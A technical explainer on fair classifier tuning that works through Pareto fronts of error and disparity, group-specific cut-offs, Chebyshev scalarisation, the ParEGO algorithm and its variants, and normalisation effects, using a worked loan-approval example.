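Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the Pareto front approves people by a cut-off on p, with a separate cut-off for each group. Their theorem also covers precision.

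The proof works by swapping decisions. Suppose a bank approves someone with a repayment probability of 0.4 and refuses someone from the same group with a probability of 0.7. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's selection rate unchanged and reduces the expected number of mistakes from 1.3 to 0.7. The bank can repeat such swaps until everyone it approves in that group is more likely to repay than everyone it refuses. Other fairness measures need a more careful exchange that keeps the group's average benefit fixed.

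The theorem assumes that both the decision and the outcome are binary and that the true probabilities are known. It also assumes that the decision maker's gain or loss depends only on the decision and the outcome, and that the rules for different groups can vary independently. It allows only one fairness score, built from one average per group, so it does not cover equalised odds, which compares two rates at once. Zeng and colleagues prove separately that the best rules for equalised odds are also cut-offs by group.

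Surprisingly, a cut-off in the theorem can be an upper bound, so that the rule favours people with *low* probabilities. Wilms and Heitz illustrate this with two synthetic groups of equal size, whose average success probabilities are 0.45 and 0.625. The decision maker gains 1 from each correct positive decision, loses 0.5 from each wrong one and gets nothing from a negative decision. Without a fairness goal, the best cut-off is therefore one third for both groups. Wilms and Heitz tested 1,000 cut-offs per group as both lower and upper bounds, giving four million rules.

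With fairness measured by selection rates, every rule on the front set an ordinary lower bound on the predicted probability. A second measure compared the average benefit to each group, counting +1 for a correct positive decision and −1 for a wrong one. This could describe, for example, a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. When the gap in average benefit had to be below 0.18, the best rules set an upper bound for the second group. In the medical example, this means withholding treatment from the patients in that group who are most likely to be ill.

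The second group is better off, so one way to close the gap is to take benefit away from it. If the decision maker refuses someone who is certain to be ill, the decision maker loses 1 and the group loses 1 unit of benefit. Refusing someone with a probability of 0.6 loses the decision maker 0.4 but removes only 0.2 units of benefit, which is twice the loss per unit. The decision maker therefore loses least by equalising through refusals of the people who need the treatment most. Upper bounds can appear when the expected benefit of a positive decision changes sign somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1, here at 0.5. They can also appear for precision. They don't appear for gaps in selection rates or true positive rates, where a positive decision counts as the same benefit for everyone the measure includes.

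A convex front therefore isn't necessarily a decent one. In this example, the gap in average benefit is linear in the rule, so the curve is convex down to parity, and a search using the weighted mean will easily find the upper-bound rules.

### Why a tuner's front can have dents

The proof of convexity needs mixtures of models, which the tuner's search space doesn't contain because each configuration produces one deterministic model. An equal mixture of a depth-3 tree and a depth-9 tree is not a depth-6 tree, for example, and there may be no configuration whose accuracy and fairness are near the midpoint between theirs.

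Deterministic decisions alone would make only small dents in the trade-off curve. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) plots every attainable combination of performance and disparity for a finite population. Randomised rules fill a convex polygon, and deterministic rules give a dense grid of points inside it, where neighbouring points differ by one person's decision. In the loan data, changing one decision moves the error by 0.001 and the unprivileged group's selection rate by 0.0033, so dents from this source would be too small to matter. C lies much further than that from the line between B and E. Large dents like this one come from having only a few hundred models to choose from.

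The polygon also shows how much the front depends on the information a rule may use. Laufer and colleagues allow the rule to use everyone's true outcome, and they measure performance as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. With a multiple of 1, their formula gives 0.877 for the loan data. Any classifier that scores less than this has an alternative with equal selection rates and at least the same performance. B scores 0.566, so by that standard it involves no trade-off. But no bank knows in advance who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues say that a reasonable model can't reach every point in the polygon.

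### Objections to drawing lots

The developer could run a weighted-mean sweep, keep the supported models, and then mix them. This needs no extra training, but mixing the models causes a problem for applicants.

B refuses 224 of the 1,000 people in the loan data. Under the mixture that beats D, each of them has a 40% chance of being assigned to E and getting the loan. About 90 are approved by chance and about 134 are refused. A refused applicant could point to an identical applicant who got a loan, and the bank's only explanation would be the random draw. Refused applicants would also have a reason to keep applying until the draw assigned them to E. The bank could prevent this by fixing each person's draw permanently, but its decisions would be just as arbitrary.

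A partial reply is that luck already decides some cases, even when the deployed model is deterministic. Laufer and colleagues discuss *model multiplicity*, the finding that equally accurate models often disagree about particular people, and the choice among such models may depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed. But a deterministic model does give identical applicants the same answer, which seems to have some value in lending. Randomisation is easier to defend where lotteries are already familiar, such as in the allocation of school places.

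### Adding group cut-offs to the search

A developer who rejects lotteries can smooth the front by adding one cut-off per group to the configuration. If the model outputs a probability for each applicant, the developer can try another pair of cut-offs by recounting the predictions, without retraining the model. The points then lie close together, because a small change in a cut-off affects only a few people. The front can still be non-convex in places if the model ranks people badly in some range, since convexity is guaranteed only for the true probabilities.

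Wilms and Heitz did this on the Adult dataset, US census records in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 records without the protected attribute and tested 100 × 100 pairs of cut-offs on 40,222 others. The resulting front of accuracy against the gap in selection rates clearly dominated the front from an algorithm by Liu and Vicente, which optimises both objectives during training. Part of that advantage is unrelated to using different cut-offs for each group. At the point of highest accuracy, where both groups should have the same cut-off, Liu and Vicente's algorithm still lost accuracy because it produced a blurred version of that cut-off.

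Separate cut-offs pose a legal difficulty because they treat people differently based on their group. Laufer and colleagues explain that US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which includes explicit use of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral-looking rules with unjustified or avoidable effects on a group. A bank that sets separate cut-offs to avoid a disparate impact claim may expose itself to a disparate treatment claim.

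A model can apply different cut-offs to different groups even without access to group membership. Liu and Vicente's algorithm had no such access, but Wilms and Heitz reconstructed its decisions at a gap of 0.05 and found that it had lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other. Other features presumably served as proxies for group membership. Wilms and Heitz expect any good search for accurate and fair models to tend towards the same behaviour, though they call their evidence anecdotal. If they are right, a law that forbids explicit group cut-offs but permits black-box tuning allows nearly the same thing it forbids.

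### The useless model at the fair end

A classifier that decides each application by coin toss has a disparity of zero, as E does. With a heavy enough weight on fairness, a search will return such a model unless it can find a more accurate one with almost no disparity.

This problem is mild on the ideal curve, where the fair end is the most accurate rule with zero disparity. When groups can have their own cut-offs, that rule is usually more accurate than a constant one. For a tuner without group cut-offs, a constant rule may be the only way to reach zero disparity. In the loan example, equal weights on raw error and disparity are enough to select E, which lends to everybody and scores 0.12, compared with 0.15 for B and 0.16 for A. E has the lowest score for every weight on error below 0.625.

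A constant classifier like E is useful only as a baseline. Its error is known before any training, because it equals the share of the rarer outcome, here 0.24. A bank can reach any point on the line from B to E by using B for a randomly chosen share of applicants and automatically approving the rest. C and D lie above this line, so a developer who ran 100 trials to find D would have a model that is less accurate than a random mix of B and E with the same disparity. There may still be good reasons to prefer D, such as treating identical applicants alike.

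Precision also differs here because approving everyone leaves a precision gap of 0.133 in the loan data. A heavy weight on that gap therefore wouldn't favour E.

### The case for a Chebyshev score

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer reject the weighted mean because the front might not be convex. They set two requirements for a scalarisation. Its solutions should be on the Pareto front, at least in the weak sense that nothing beats them on both objectives, and every point on the front should be a solution for some choice of weights. A weighted mean meets only the first. The Chebyshev score (also spelled Tchebycheff) meets both, and they argue that it takes no more computation.

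They trained neural networks on three tasks: predicting income with fairness by sex, predicting income with fairness by race, and predicting whether offenders would reoffend with fairness by race. With 15 weights and 100 splits of the data, they trained 1,500 networks per task. The better of their two Chebyshev variants found 44, 33 and 89 non-dominated networks respectively, compared with 13, 9 and 27 for the rival method.

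The other method was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to infer each person's group from the first network's predictions. Its objective is also a weighted sum, but with a different unfairness term, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference is due to the scalarisation. A direct test would have kept both objectives and changed only how they were combined. Wei and Niethammer also report that many weights gave nearly identical networks and that the method often produced dominated ones, which they attribute mainly to imperfect training.

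They show only that a dent is possible, not that any of the three fronts has one. The earlier convexity argument largely carries over if we allow averaging the predicted probabilities of two networks, because this never gives a higher training loss than the average of their losses. A single network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce the averaged predictions, in which case dents could arise.

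A different objection, from Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2021) in *Hybrid Neural Pareto Front (HNPF)*, is that a Chebyshev scalarisation assumes that the objectives sum to a constant, and that Wei and Niethammer don't justify this. The objection looks mistaken, because in Wei and Niethammer's formula it is the weights that sum to one, and the objectives can take any values.

Singh and colleagues make two broader complaints that are better founded. Several papers on fairness assume convexity without defending it, and every guarantee about scalarisation depends on the optimiser finding the true minimum for each weight, which is hard to ensure when the objectives aren't convex. The second complaint applies to both Chebyshev scores and weighted sums. Their claim that weighted sums are viable only when the objectives and constraints are convex is too strict, because mixing models can make the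 attainable region convex regardless of the models' internal structure.

### Trading one group's loss against another's

*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) avoids the difficulty by minimising each group's prediction loss instead of overall error and disparity. The score is then a weighted sum of the group losses. If these losses are convex in the model's parameters and at least one is strictly convex, weighted sums reach every point on the front or come arbitrarily close to it. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large coefficients meets this condition, but decision trees and neural networks generally don't.

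This version also removes the useless endpoint, E, from the front because E is worse than B for both groups. In the loan data, B misclassifies 15% of each group, while E misclassifies 20% of the privileged group and 33% of the unprivileged one. But equal error rates can hide unequal treatment, since B approves 83% of one group and 65% of the other. Tanji and colleagues therefore let the user choose a fairness measure and adjust the group weights to find the point on the front where that measure is best.

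They also tested the more common approach of adding a fairness penalty to the training loss, using logistic regression on three samples of US employment data with men and women as the groups. As they varied the penalty, the models moved well away from the front of group losses, so at least one group could have had better predictions without making the other group's worse. Such a model may still be on the front of accuracy and disparity, as E is, but its fairness comes partly from predicting worse than necessary.

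For neural networks, the weighted sum is not guaranteed to find the whole Pareto front under either choice of objectives. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, warn that combining the losses with different weights may miss parts of the front, and that in the worst case every weight produces a model that does well on only one objective.

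## How does ParEGO search, and how much of the front does it recover?

ParEGO can target every point on the Pareto front, including C and D, because it scores each trial mainly by the worse of its two weighted objectives. How much of the front it finds in about a hundred trials is less certain. It divides its trials unevenly, and in some tests it found a few stretches of the front precisely but almost no points on others.

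### One round of the search

Knowles built ParEGO from EGO, the single-objective method that Jones and colleagues published in 1998. Knowles and Hughes (2005), in *Multiobjective Optimization on a Budget of 250 Evaluations*, set out the algorithm in full. For a model with d settings to tune, it runs like this:

1. Train 11d − 1 initial configurations. To spread them out, ParEGO cuts the range of each setting into 11d − 1 equal intervals and uses every interval exactly once, an arrangement known as a Latin hypercube.
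2. Rescale error and disparity to run from 0 to 1, using their known or estimated limits.
3. Draw a weight w at random from an evenly spaced grid. For two objectives the grid has 11 weights: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
4. Recalculate the score of every past trial with the new weight.
5. Fit one surrogate model, a Gaussian process, to those scores.
6. Find the configuration with the highest expected improvement on the best of those scores.
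7. Train a model with that configuration and record its error and disparity.
8. Return to step 3 and draw again, until the budget runs out. The result is every trial that no other trial dominates.

The score in step 4 is the augmented Tchebycheff score:

score(x) = max[w × error, (1 − w) × disparity] + ρ × [w × error + (1 − w) × disparity]

Knowles and Hughes set ρ to 0.05. Without the second term, this is the plain Tchebycheff score.

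Suppose the bank has trained A, B and E, and ParEGO draws w = 0.5. The three score 0.525, 0.440 and 0.525, so B is the best so far. The surrogate predicts 0.43 for an untried configuration that resembles B and 0.33 for one that resembles D, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Expected improvement is about 0.025 for the first and 0.11 for the second, so ParEGO trains the second. Under a weighted mean with the same weight, a configuration like D had an expected improvement of 0.001.

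If the new trial turns out to be D and the next draw is w = 0.8, the scores become 0.21 for A, 0.18 for B, 0.51 for D and 0.84 for E. The search then moves toward the accurate end of the front.

Step 6 is itself a search, but it takes little compute because it evaluates candidates only on the surrogate. Knowles and Hughes use an evolutionary algorithm that starts from 20 candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Five are slightly changed copies of the five best trials under the current weight, and the other 15 are spread across the whole space.

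The initial design takes up much of a small budget. With five settings it needs 54 trials, more than half of a budget of 100, and with ten settings it needs 109. Later software often uses a smaller initial design. mlr3mbo's *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via ParEGO*, a manual page for a tuning package in R, gives a default of four trials per setting, or 20 trials for five settings.

### Why a corner reaches into a dent

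With the plain Tchebycheff score, every outcome that scores c or less has an error of at most c/w and a disparity of at most c/(1 − w). These outcomes fill a rectangle with one corner at the origin, and those that score exactly c lie on its top and right edges. As c falls, the rectangle shrinks and its top-right corner moves towards the origin along a straight line whose direction depends on w. The configuration with the lowest score is the last one left in the rectangle.

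C wins when the rectangle's outer corner is at C. This happens at w = 0.625, where C's rescaled error of 0.40 and rescaled disparity of 0.67 have equal weighted values. Any other configuration in the rectangle would be at least as good as C on both objectives. Since C is on the Pareto front, the rectangle can contain no other configuration except one that ties with C exactly.

This argument holds for a front of any shape, because the weight w = disparity / (error + disparity), calculated for any point on the front, puts the corner on that point. The weighted mean fails at C because its line of equal score is straight.

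The corner can also space the points more evenly. On a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the selected point has error 1 − w, so 11 evenly spaced weights give 11 evenly spaced points. With the same weights, a weighted mean would give at most three points.

This doesn't hold on every front. On the sharply bent front from earlier, where disparity = 0.01/error, the plain Tchebycheff score gives a winning error of 0.1 × √((1 − w)/w) if both objectives are measured from zero. The weighted mean gives the same formula, so the nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 again cluster around the bend. Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*, mention a long-standing criticism that the Chebyshev score produces points that lack diversity and uniformity.

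### What ρ does

The plain score depends only on the larger weighted objective, so it can tie two configurations even when one dominates the other. Suppose the bank also trains a configuration G, with the same error as D (0.20) but a disparity of 0.10 instead of 0.09, so D dominates G. At w = 0.5, error is the larger weighted objective for both, so both score 0.30 and an optimiser could return G. With ρ = 0.05, D scores 0.3275 and G scores 0.3289, which breaks the tie in D's favour.

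The ρ term tilts the two arms of the L. With ρ = 0.05, ParEGO accepts a one-unit worsening in the larger weighted objective if the smaller one improves by more than (1 + ρ)/ρ = 21 units. Knowles and Hughes explain that the term ensures that all minima are *proper* Pareto optima, points where the exchange rate between the objectives stays within some limit.

This needs both weights to be positive, but one of them is zero at two of the 11 points in the grid. At w = 0, the classifier that refuses every loan ties with E, as it did under the weighted mean.

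As ρ grows, the L-shaped line of equal score opens toward the straight line of the weighted mean, and points in dents in the front stop winning. In the loan example, C no longer wins at any weight once ρ reaches about 1.16, and D once ρ reaches about 2.55. At ρ = 0.05, both still win at some weights. With this ρ, a configuration can lose at the weights that put it at the corner of the L only if a rival gives up one weighted unit on one objective and gains more than 21 on the other, and few banks would mind missing the losing configuration in that case.

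### Which classifiers the weights favour

With ρ = 0.05, the six candidates score as follows at five different weights:

| Candidate | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 | w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.21 | **0.05** |
| B | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.35 | **0.18** | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.36 | **0.29** | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.38 | **0.33** | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| E | **0.32** | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
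| F | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Every classifier on the front wins somewhere, and F wins nowhere. The weighted mean had winning weights only for A, B and E. But the ranges of winning weights differ a lot in width:

| Winner | Range of w | Share of uniform draws | Weights in the grid of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | below 0.34 | 34% | 4 |
| D | 0.34 to 0.53 | 19% | 2 |
| C | 0.53 to 0.67 | 14% | 1 |
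| B | 0.67 to 0.91 | 24% | 3 |
| A | above 0.91 | 9% | 1 |

With five settings and a budget of 100 trials, ParEGO has 46 left after the initial design. On average, the largest share of these, about 17, goes to E, the classifier that approves everybody, and about four each go to C and A. The chance that ParEGO never draws the one weight at which C wins is (10/11)^46, or about 1%.

These trials can still be useful. E's share is large because the front has a wide gap between D and E, and trials with E's weights might find a configuration in that gap that scores better than E on some of those weights. If the gap is really empty, though, ParEGO can't move its trials elsewhere in response, because it draws the weights without regard to earlier results. Knowles and Hughes list adapting the weights during the search as future work.

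A developer who doesn't want E can restrict the draws of w to 0.4 and above. *A Flexible Framework for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization using Random Scalarizations*, by Paria, Kandasamy and Póczos, develops this idea by letting the user choose the probability distribution of the weights to steer the search towards part of the front. To choose the distribution well, the user needs some idea of where the interesting part lies.

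ParEGO may also miss the best classifier for a weight it draws, because each draw usually gets a single trial and the surrogate may be wrong about where the best score is. Trials at neighbouring weights help, since every trial is used to fit the surrogate, whatever its weight.

### Knowles's tests

Knowles (2006) compared ParEGO with NSGA-II, a popular evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of solutions and breeds new ones from the best. The tests used nine mathematical functions that stand in for expensive experiments, each with two to eight settings and two or three objectives. Knowles compared the results after 100 and about 250 evaluations.

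According to Knowles and Hughes, ParEGO beat NSGA-II on all nine functions under two measures of quality in the 2004 technical report that preceded the article. Its results also varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation often 10 to 100 times smaller. On the *ParEGO* web page, Knowles stresses its advantage in the worst case. Worst-case performance matters for tuning because a developer whose trials take two hours each will probably run the search only once.

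NSGA-II beat random search, but it was not a strong baseline at a budget of 250 evaluations. With a population of 20, it runs for about 12 generations, and researchers usually give such algorithms tens of thousands of evaluations.

Knowles and Hughes then compared ParEGO with Bin_MSOPS, another algorithm designed for few evaluations, which repeatedly divides the space of settings and samples the largest empty regions near good solutions. Over 21 runs per function, ParEGO had the larger average hypervolume on seven of the nine functions after 100 evaluations and on six after 250. It succeeded most clearly on functions where few configurations lie near the front. On two of these, OKA1 and OKA2, it did better with 250 evaluations than random search did with 1,000.

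VLMOP2, one of the problems on which ParEGO did worse than its rival, is more relevant to dents because its front bulges away from the origin. A weighted mean would find only the ends of this front, while a Tchebycheff score can in principle reach every point and so should do well. After 250 evaluations, however, ParEGO's average hypervolume was 0.311 and its rival's was 0.324. The deficit is only 4%, but Knowles and Hughes attribute it to a general tendency of ParEGO to converge aggressively on parts of the front and sometimes fail to spread along it. The same thing happened on KNO1, where ParEGO scored 84 against 95.

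All nine functions are noise-free, and Knowles and Hughes restrict their claims to problems where repeated evaluations give very similar results and the landscape isn't highly rugged. Group fairness measured on a small test set may not meet the first condition.

### What the theory guarantees

Paria and colleagues prove that a search with random weights eventually finds a near-best configuration for almost every weight. They measure failure by the *Bayes regret*, which is the gap between the best score the search has found for a weight and the best score attainable for that weight, averaged over the distribution of weights.

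Suppose the six loan candidates are the only possible configurations and a search has found A, B and E. Under the augmented Tchebycheff score at w = 0.5, the best model found is B, at 0.440, and the best attainable is D, at 0.328, so the shortfall is about 0.11. At w = 0.6 the shortfall is 0.06, because the search missed C. Under a weighted mean, the shortfall is zero at every weight, because the best candidate is always A, B or E. The value of a regret guarantee therefore depends on the scalarisation used to measure regret.

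The theorem bounds the total shortfall over T trials by a quantity that grows roughly as √(T × γ × ln T). Here γ measures how much T trials could reveal about the objectives, and it grows slowly for very smooth functions. The bound on the average shortfall per trial then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many trials.

The proof assumes that each objective is a random draw from a known Gaussian process and that the noise is independent and normally distributed. The score must also be continuous and improve whenever every objective improves. More importantly, the method in the theorem differs from Knowles's by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each objective and replacing expected improvement with one of two other rules. Upper confidence bound gives each objective an optimistic value and combines these values. Thompson sampling draws one random function from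 each surrogate and looks for the configuration that would be best if those functions were true. Paria and colleagues state that no bound like the theorem's exists for ParEGO.

Zhang and Golovin object that low Bayes regret doesn't guarantee recovering more than one Pareto-optimal point. They are right in general, because the theorem allows scores that pick the same winner at every weight. Tchebycheff scores pick different winners as the weights vary, but the theorem alone guarantees little about coverage.

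Their own result ties random weights to hypervolume. Stand at the reference point and look along a ray at an angle θ into the region of better outcomes. Let r(θ) be the distance along the ray to the edge of the region that the found configurations dominate. For one configuration that improves on the reference point by a in error and b in disparity, the ray leaves its rectangle at a distance of min(a/cos θ, b/sin θ), and r(θ) is the largest such distance over all the configurations. The area of a region in polar coordinates is half the integral of r², so with two objectives

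hypervolume = (π/4) × average of r(θ)², with θ uniform between 0° and 90°

In the loan example, a ray leaves the reference point (0.25, 0.20) at 45°. C improves on the reference point by 0.07 in error and 0.08 in disparity, so the ray exits C's rectangle at a distance of 0.07/cos 45° ≈ 0.099. It exits the rectangles of B and D at 0.071 and those of A and E sooner, so C wins at that angle.

Each ray defines a scalarisation, min(a/cos θ, b/sin θ)², which is closely related to the Tchebycheff score but measures improvement from a bad point instead of distance from a good one. A search that draws θ at random and tries to maximise this score therefore works on one random slice of the hypervolume at a time, without calculating the hypervolume itself. Zhang and Golovin prove, under similar assumptions, that with upper confidence bounds or Thompson sampling, the gap between the hypervolume found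 and the maximum shrinks at about the same 1/√T rate. The guarantee covers the whole front, including any dents.

In experiments on standard two-objective test functions, the proposed scalarisation did better than others, but the difference was smaller when the front was even somewhat convex.

### One surrogate or two

Knowles fits one surrogate to the combined score, and most software does the same. According to its reference page, SMAC's ParEGO class combines objectives already rescaled to between 0 and 1 into a single score to minimize, with ρ = 0.05 by default. mlr3mbo also refits one surrogate to the combined score at every step. For two objectives, its default grid has 101 weights, compared with 11 in Knowles's.

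BoTorch, an open-source library from Meta, has a version of ParEGO called qLogNParEGO, which instead uses a model that predicts error and disparity separately. To evaluate an untried configuration, it draws many random pairs of error and disparity from the model's predictions, calculates the Chebyshev score of each pair and estimates the expected improvement from those scores. It also draws weights from the whole continuous range rather than from a grid. BoTorch maximizes objectives, so a developer has to reverse the signs of error and disparity.

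The order of modelling and combining matters because the maximum has a sharp corner, which smooth surrogates fit poorly. If error rises and disparity falls as a setting changes, the score is lowest at that corner, so a surrogate fitted to the combined score is least reliable at the optimum. Each new weight moves the corner, and the surrogate has to be fitted again. Separate surrogates for error and disparity don't have to fit the corner, because the optimiser applies the maximum to their predictions afterwards. They can also be reused unchanged when the weight changes.

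A second problem is that the predictions are uncertain. Suppose the weighted error and weighted disparity of a configuration are independent, each with a predicted mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The larger of the two then has a mean of 0.328, not 0.30, because either value might turn out high. Its distribution is also skewed, so the closed-form formula for expected improvement no longer applies, which is why BoTorch draws samples.

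Disparity also has a kink at parity, because it is the absolute value of a signed gap. BoTorch lets the user transform the model's predictions before it applies the Chebyshev score, so a developer could model the signed gap, which may pass smoothly through zero, and take the absolute value afterwards. This isn't possible with a single surrogate on the combined score.

The experimental evidence is less one-sided than these arguments. *Surrogate Strategies for Scalarisation-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimizers* (Mo, Duro and Purshouse, 2025) compared the two designs on 55 two-objective test problems, each with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 settings. Separate surrogates did better with up to five settings, which agrees with an earlier, smaller comparison by Chugh. The single surrogate did better with 10 and 20 settings, and on some problems with 20 settings, separate surrogates did no better than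 random search.

The cause may be the sampling rather than the separate surrogates. When Mo and colleagues replaced the exact formula for expected improvement in the single-surrogate version with estimates from 200 samples each, that version also did badly in high dimensions. BoTorch uses a logarithmic form of expected improvement, so this result may not apply to it.

A third method, TPB, did better than both in most of these comparisons. It spends the first part of its budget optimising each objective separately to locate the two ends of the front, then searches between them. ParEGO only estimates those ends from the trials it has so far. Mo and colleagues caution that their quality measure favours algorithms that are quick to reach the box bounded by the best and worst values on the front.

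Both designs of ParEGO can suggest several configurations at once, since different weights give different targets. A developer with many machines can evaluate these in parallel, which removes some of the disadvantage of a sequential search. *Model Based Multi Objective Optimization* compares batch versions of four algorithms with their sequential originals and reports significant improvements for ParEGO in particular.

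### ParEGO against hypervolume improvement

The main alternative within Bayesian optimisation models each objective separately, without weights, and picks the configuration with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. Suppose the bank has found A, B and E, with a hypervolume of 0.0067. Adding D would increase this by 0.0024, adding C would increase it by 0.0018, and adding a near copy of B would increase it by almost nothing. The method therefore looks for D first and generally favours configurations that fill gaps in the front, whereas ParEGO fills a gap only when it happens to draw a suitable weight.

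Paria and colleagues note that the computation needed for expected hypervolume improvement grows exponentially with the number of objectives, while ParEGO fits one Gaussian process however many there are. In *Update of PHYSBO*, Motoyama, Yoshimi and colleagues (2026) measured running times in PHYSBO, an optimisation library for physics and materials science. As they added objectives, ParEGO's running time stayed almost constant, while that of a method based on the probability of increasing the hypervolume grew exponentially.

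This hardly matters for accuracy and one fairness measure, because hypervolume is quick to calculate with only two objectives. Knowles also argues on his web page that the optimiser's own computing time is effectively irrelevant when evaluations are expensive. It is more useful to compare the methods by how much of the front each finds per trial.

Motoyama and colleagues also compared results after 50 evaluations. On VLMOP2, the hypervolume method scored 0.3285, while ParEGO scored 0.1800 and found a sparse front. ParEGO scored higher on a second problem with constraints and an irregular front, reaching 975.9 compared with 932.1 for the hypervolume method.

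These figures may be weak evidence about Knowles's algorithm, because PHYSBO maximises its objectives, but the formula Motoyama and colleagues give for ParEGO adds a small weighted sum to the *maximum* of the weighted objectives. When larger is better, the worse objective is the minimum. For maximisation, *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) defines the score as the minimum of the weighted objectives plus ρ times their weighted sum.

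The difference affects which candidates win. If the loan candidates' rescaled values are reversed so that larger is better, A becomes (1, 0), D becomes (0.4, 0.5) and E becomes (0, 1). At w = 0.5, the formula with the maximum gives A and E 0.525 each and D 0.27, the lowest score on the front. A or E wins at every weight. A search with this rule would therefore favor the two ends of the front and do worse than a weighted mean, which at least finds B.

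If PHYSBO's code follows the printed formula, that would explain the sparse front on VLMOP2. The result from PHYSBO's third method supports this explanation. That method also fits one surrogate to one combined number, but it bases the number on a trial's rank: trials that nothing dominates come first, then those that would be undominated without the first group, and so on. It reached 0.3092 on VLMOP2, so having a single surrogate was probably not the problem. ParEGO's success on the other problem is also consistent with this explanation, because that problem's reference point is at or beyond the worst values the objectives can take, which rewards finding extremes. A developer who uses any ParEGO implementation should check whether it expects objectives to be maximized or minimized.

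*Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer, 2026) provides a more informative comparison on tuning tasks. Different settings matter for different trade-offs, so its version of ParEGO, called HPI-ParEGO, estimates at each step how much each setting contributes to the predicted improvement under the current weight. It then tunes only the smallest group of settings that together account for 80% of that improvement and fixes the others at their values in the best trial so far. The estimates use Shapley values, which average a setting's contribution over all the combinations of other settings that the search might tune along with it.

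They built this on SMAC3's ParEGO, with a random forest as the surrogate. A random forest predicts in steps, so the kink created by taking a maximum affects it less than it would a smooth Gaussian process. They changed the weights every ten trials instead of every trial, to give the search time to exploit each reduced set of settings. One trial in ten used random settings.

HPI-ParEGO improved the final front by 71% over standard ParEGO on synthetic functions and by 62% on tuning tasks with seven or eight settings, measured by the average distance from a reference front to the nearest points found. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues chose the main tuning tasks because the importance of settings varied with the trade-off, which favours their method, but HPI-ParEGO also beat standard ParEGO on randomly chosen tasks. The extra calculation took about 9 seconds per trial on the tuning tasks, which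 is negligible beside a two-hour training run.

Expected hypervolume improvement did very well on the synthetic functions in the same study, but it stagnated early on the tuning tasks, where HPI-ParEGO overtook it after 15 to 20% of the trials. HPI-ParEGO runs as ordinary ParEGO until a third of the trials are over and only then starts fixing settings, so the new technique presumably didn't contribute to this early lead.

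That is limited evidence in favour of ParEGO for tuning. The hypervolume method came from a different package, Optuna, with default settings and a different surrogate, so the study compares whole programs and not just rules for choosing the next trial. The trial results were also predicted from stored benchmark data, not measured in fresh training runs. Still, most of the evidence for both ParEGO and hypervolume methods comes from smooth test functions, and in this study success on those functions was a poor predictor of which program would do better at tuning.

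## How do scale and noise distort the single score?

An equally weighted mean of error and disparity can pick A, B or E from the same six loan models, depending only on how the software rescales the two measures. Measurement noise adds to this problem because a search favours models that score well on the validation data, including those that do so only by chance.

### Units pick the winner

The table below shows which candidate has the lowest score at w = 0.5 under four ways of scaling the same results:

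| Scaling | Disparity points that offset one point of error in the mean | Mean picks | ParEGO's score picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 1.0 | E | B |
| Range of the front | 1.8 | B | D |
| Disparity range stretched to 0.60 | 6.0 | A | B |
| Error range stretched to 0.76 | 0.29 | E | E |

The third row shows the effect of one bad early trial with a disparity of 0.60 and an error of, say, 0.22. A's rescaled disparity drops from 1 to 0.30 and B's from 0.83 to 0.25. The unfairness of both models now hardly counts, and A wins with a mean of 0.15 against 0.175 for B. In the fourth row, the bad trial is the classifier that refuses every loan, with an error of 0.76. A tuner could produce such a classifier by giving defaulters far too much weight in training. With that trial included, all the other errors are small after rescaling, so E wins.

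Shifting an objective by a constant never changes the winner under a weighted mean, but it can under a Tchebycheff score. On raw values, B wins under ParEGO's score if both objectives are measured from zero, and D wins if they are measured from the best values found.

These distortions do the most damage to a search with one fixed weight, because they change its only target. ParEGO draws many weights, and every point on the front still scores best at some of them after the disparity range widens to 0.60. But the share of draws where A or B scores best rises from 33% to 62%, and E's share falls from 34% to 13%. A sweep of weighted means also still finds A, B and E, though only one of eleven evenly spaced weights selects B, down from two.

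### Ranges that move during the search

The standard name for the rescaling in the loan example is min–max normalisation. SMAC3 includes the bad trials when it calculates the range, so the range can widen during a search but never shrink. If the trial with a disparity of 0.60 comes thirtieth, an equal-weight search moves towards B for the first 29 trials and towards A from then on.

A range based only on the current front ignores both bad trials, because other trials dominate them. *sParEGO* (Duro, Purshouse and colleagues, 2019) rescales this way, using running estimates of each objective's best value and its worst value on the front. The target still changes when the search finds a new end of the front. With A to D known, one point of error offsets 1.5 points of disparity at equal weights, and finding E raises that to 1.8 points.

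A developer who already knows how much disparity is equivalent to one point of error can avoid the problem by not normalising. If a bank values one point of error as much as two points of disparity, it can minimise 2 × error + disparity on the raw values. B then has the lowest score, 0.45, and later trials cannot change how the score is calculated.

### Ranks instead of values

Another option is to replace each value with its rank among the trials so far. *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives*, by Egele, Chang and colleagues, computes this rank as the share of trials whose value is no higher. An outlier then counts only as the worst trial, however far it is from the others. Ranking preserves the order of the trials on each objective, so it doesn't change which configurations are on the Pareto front.

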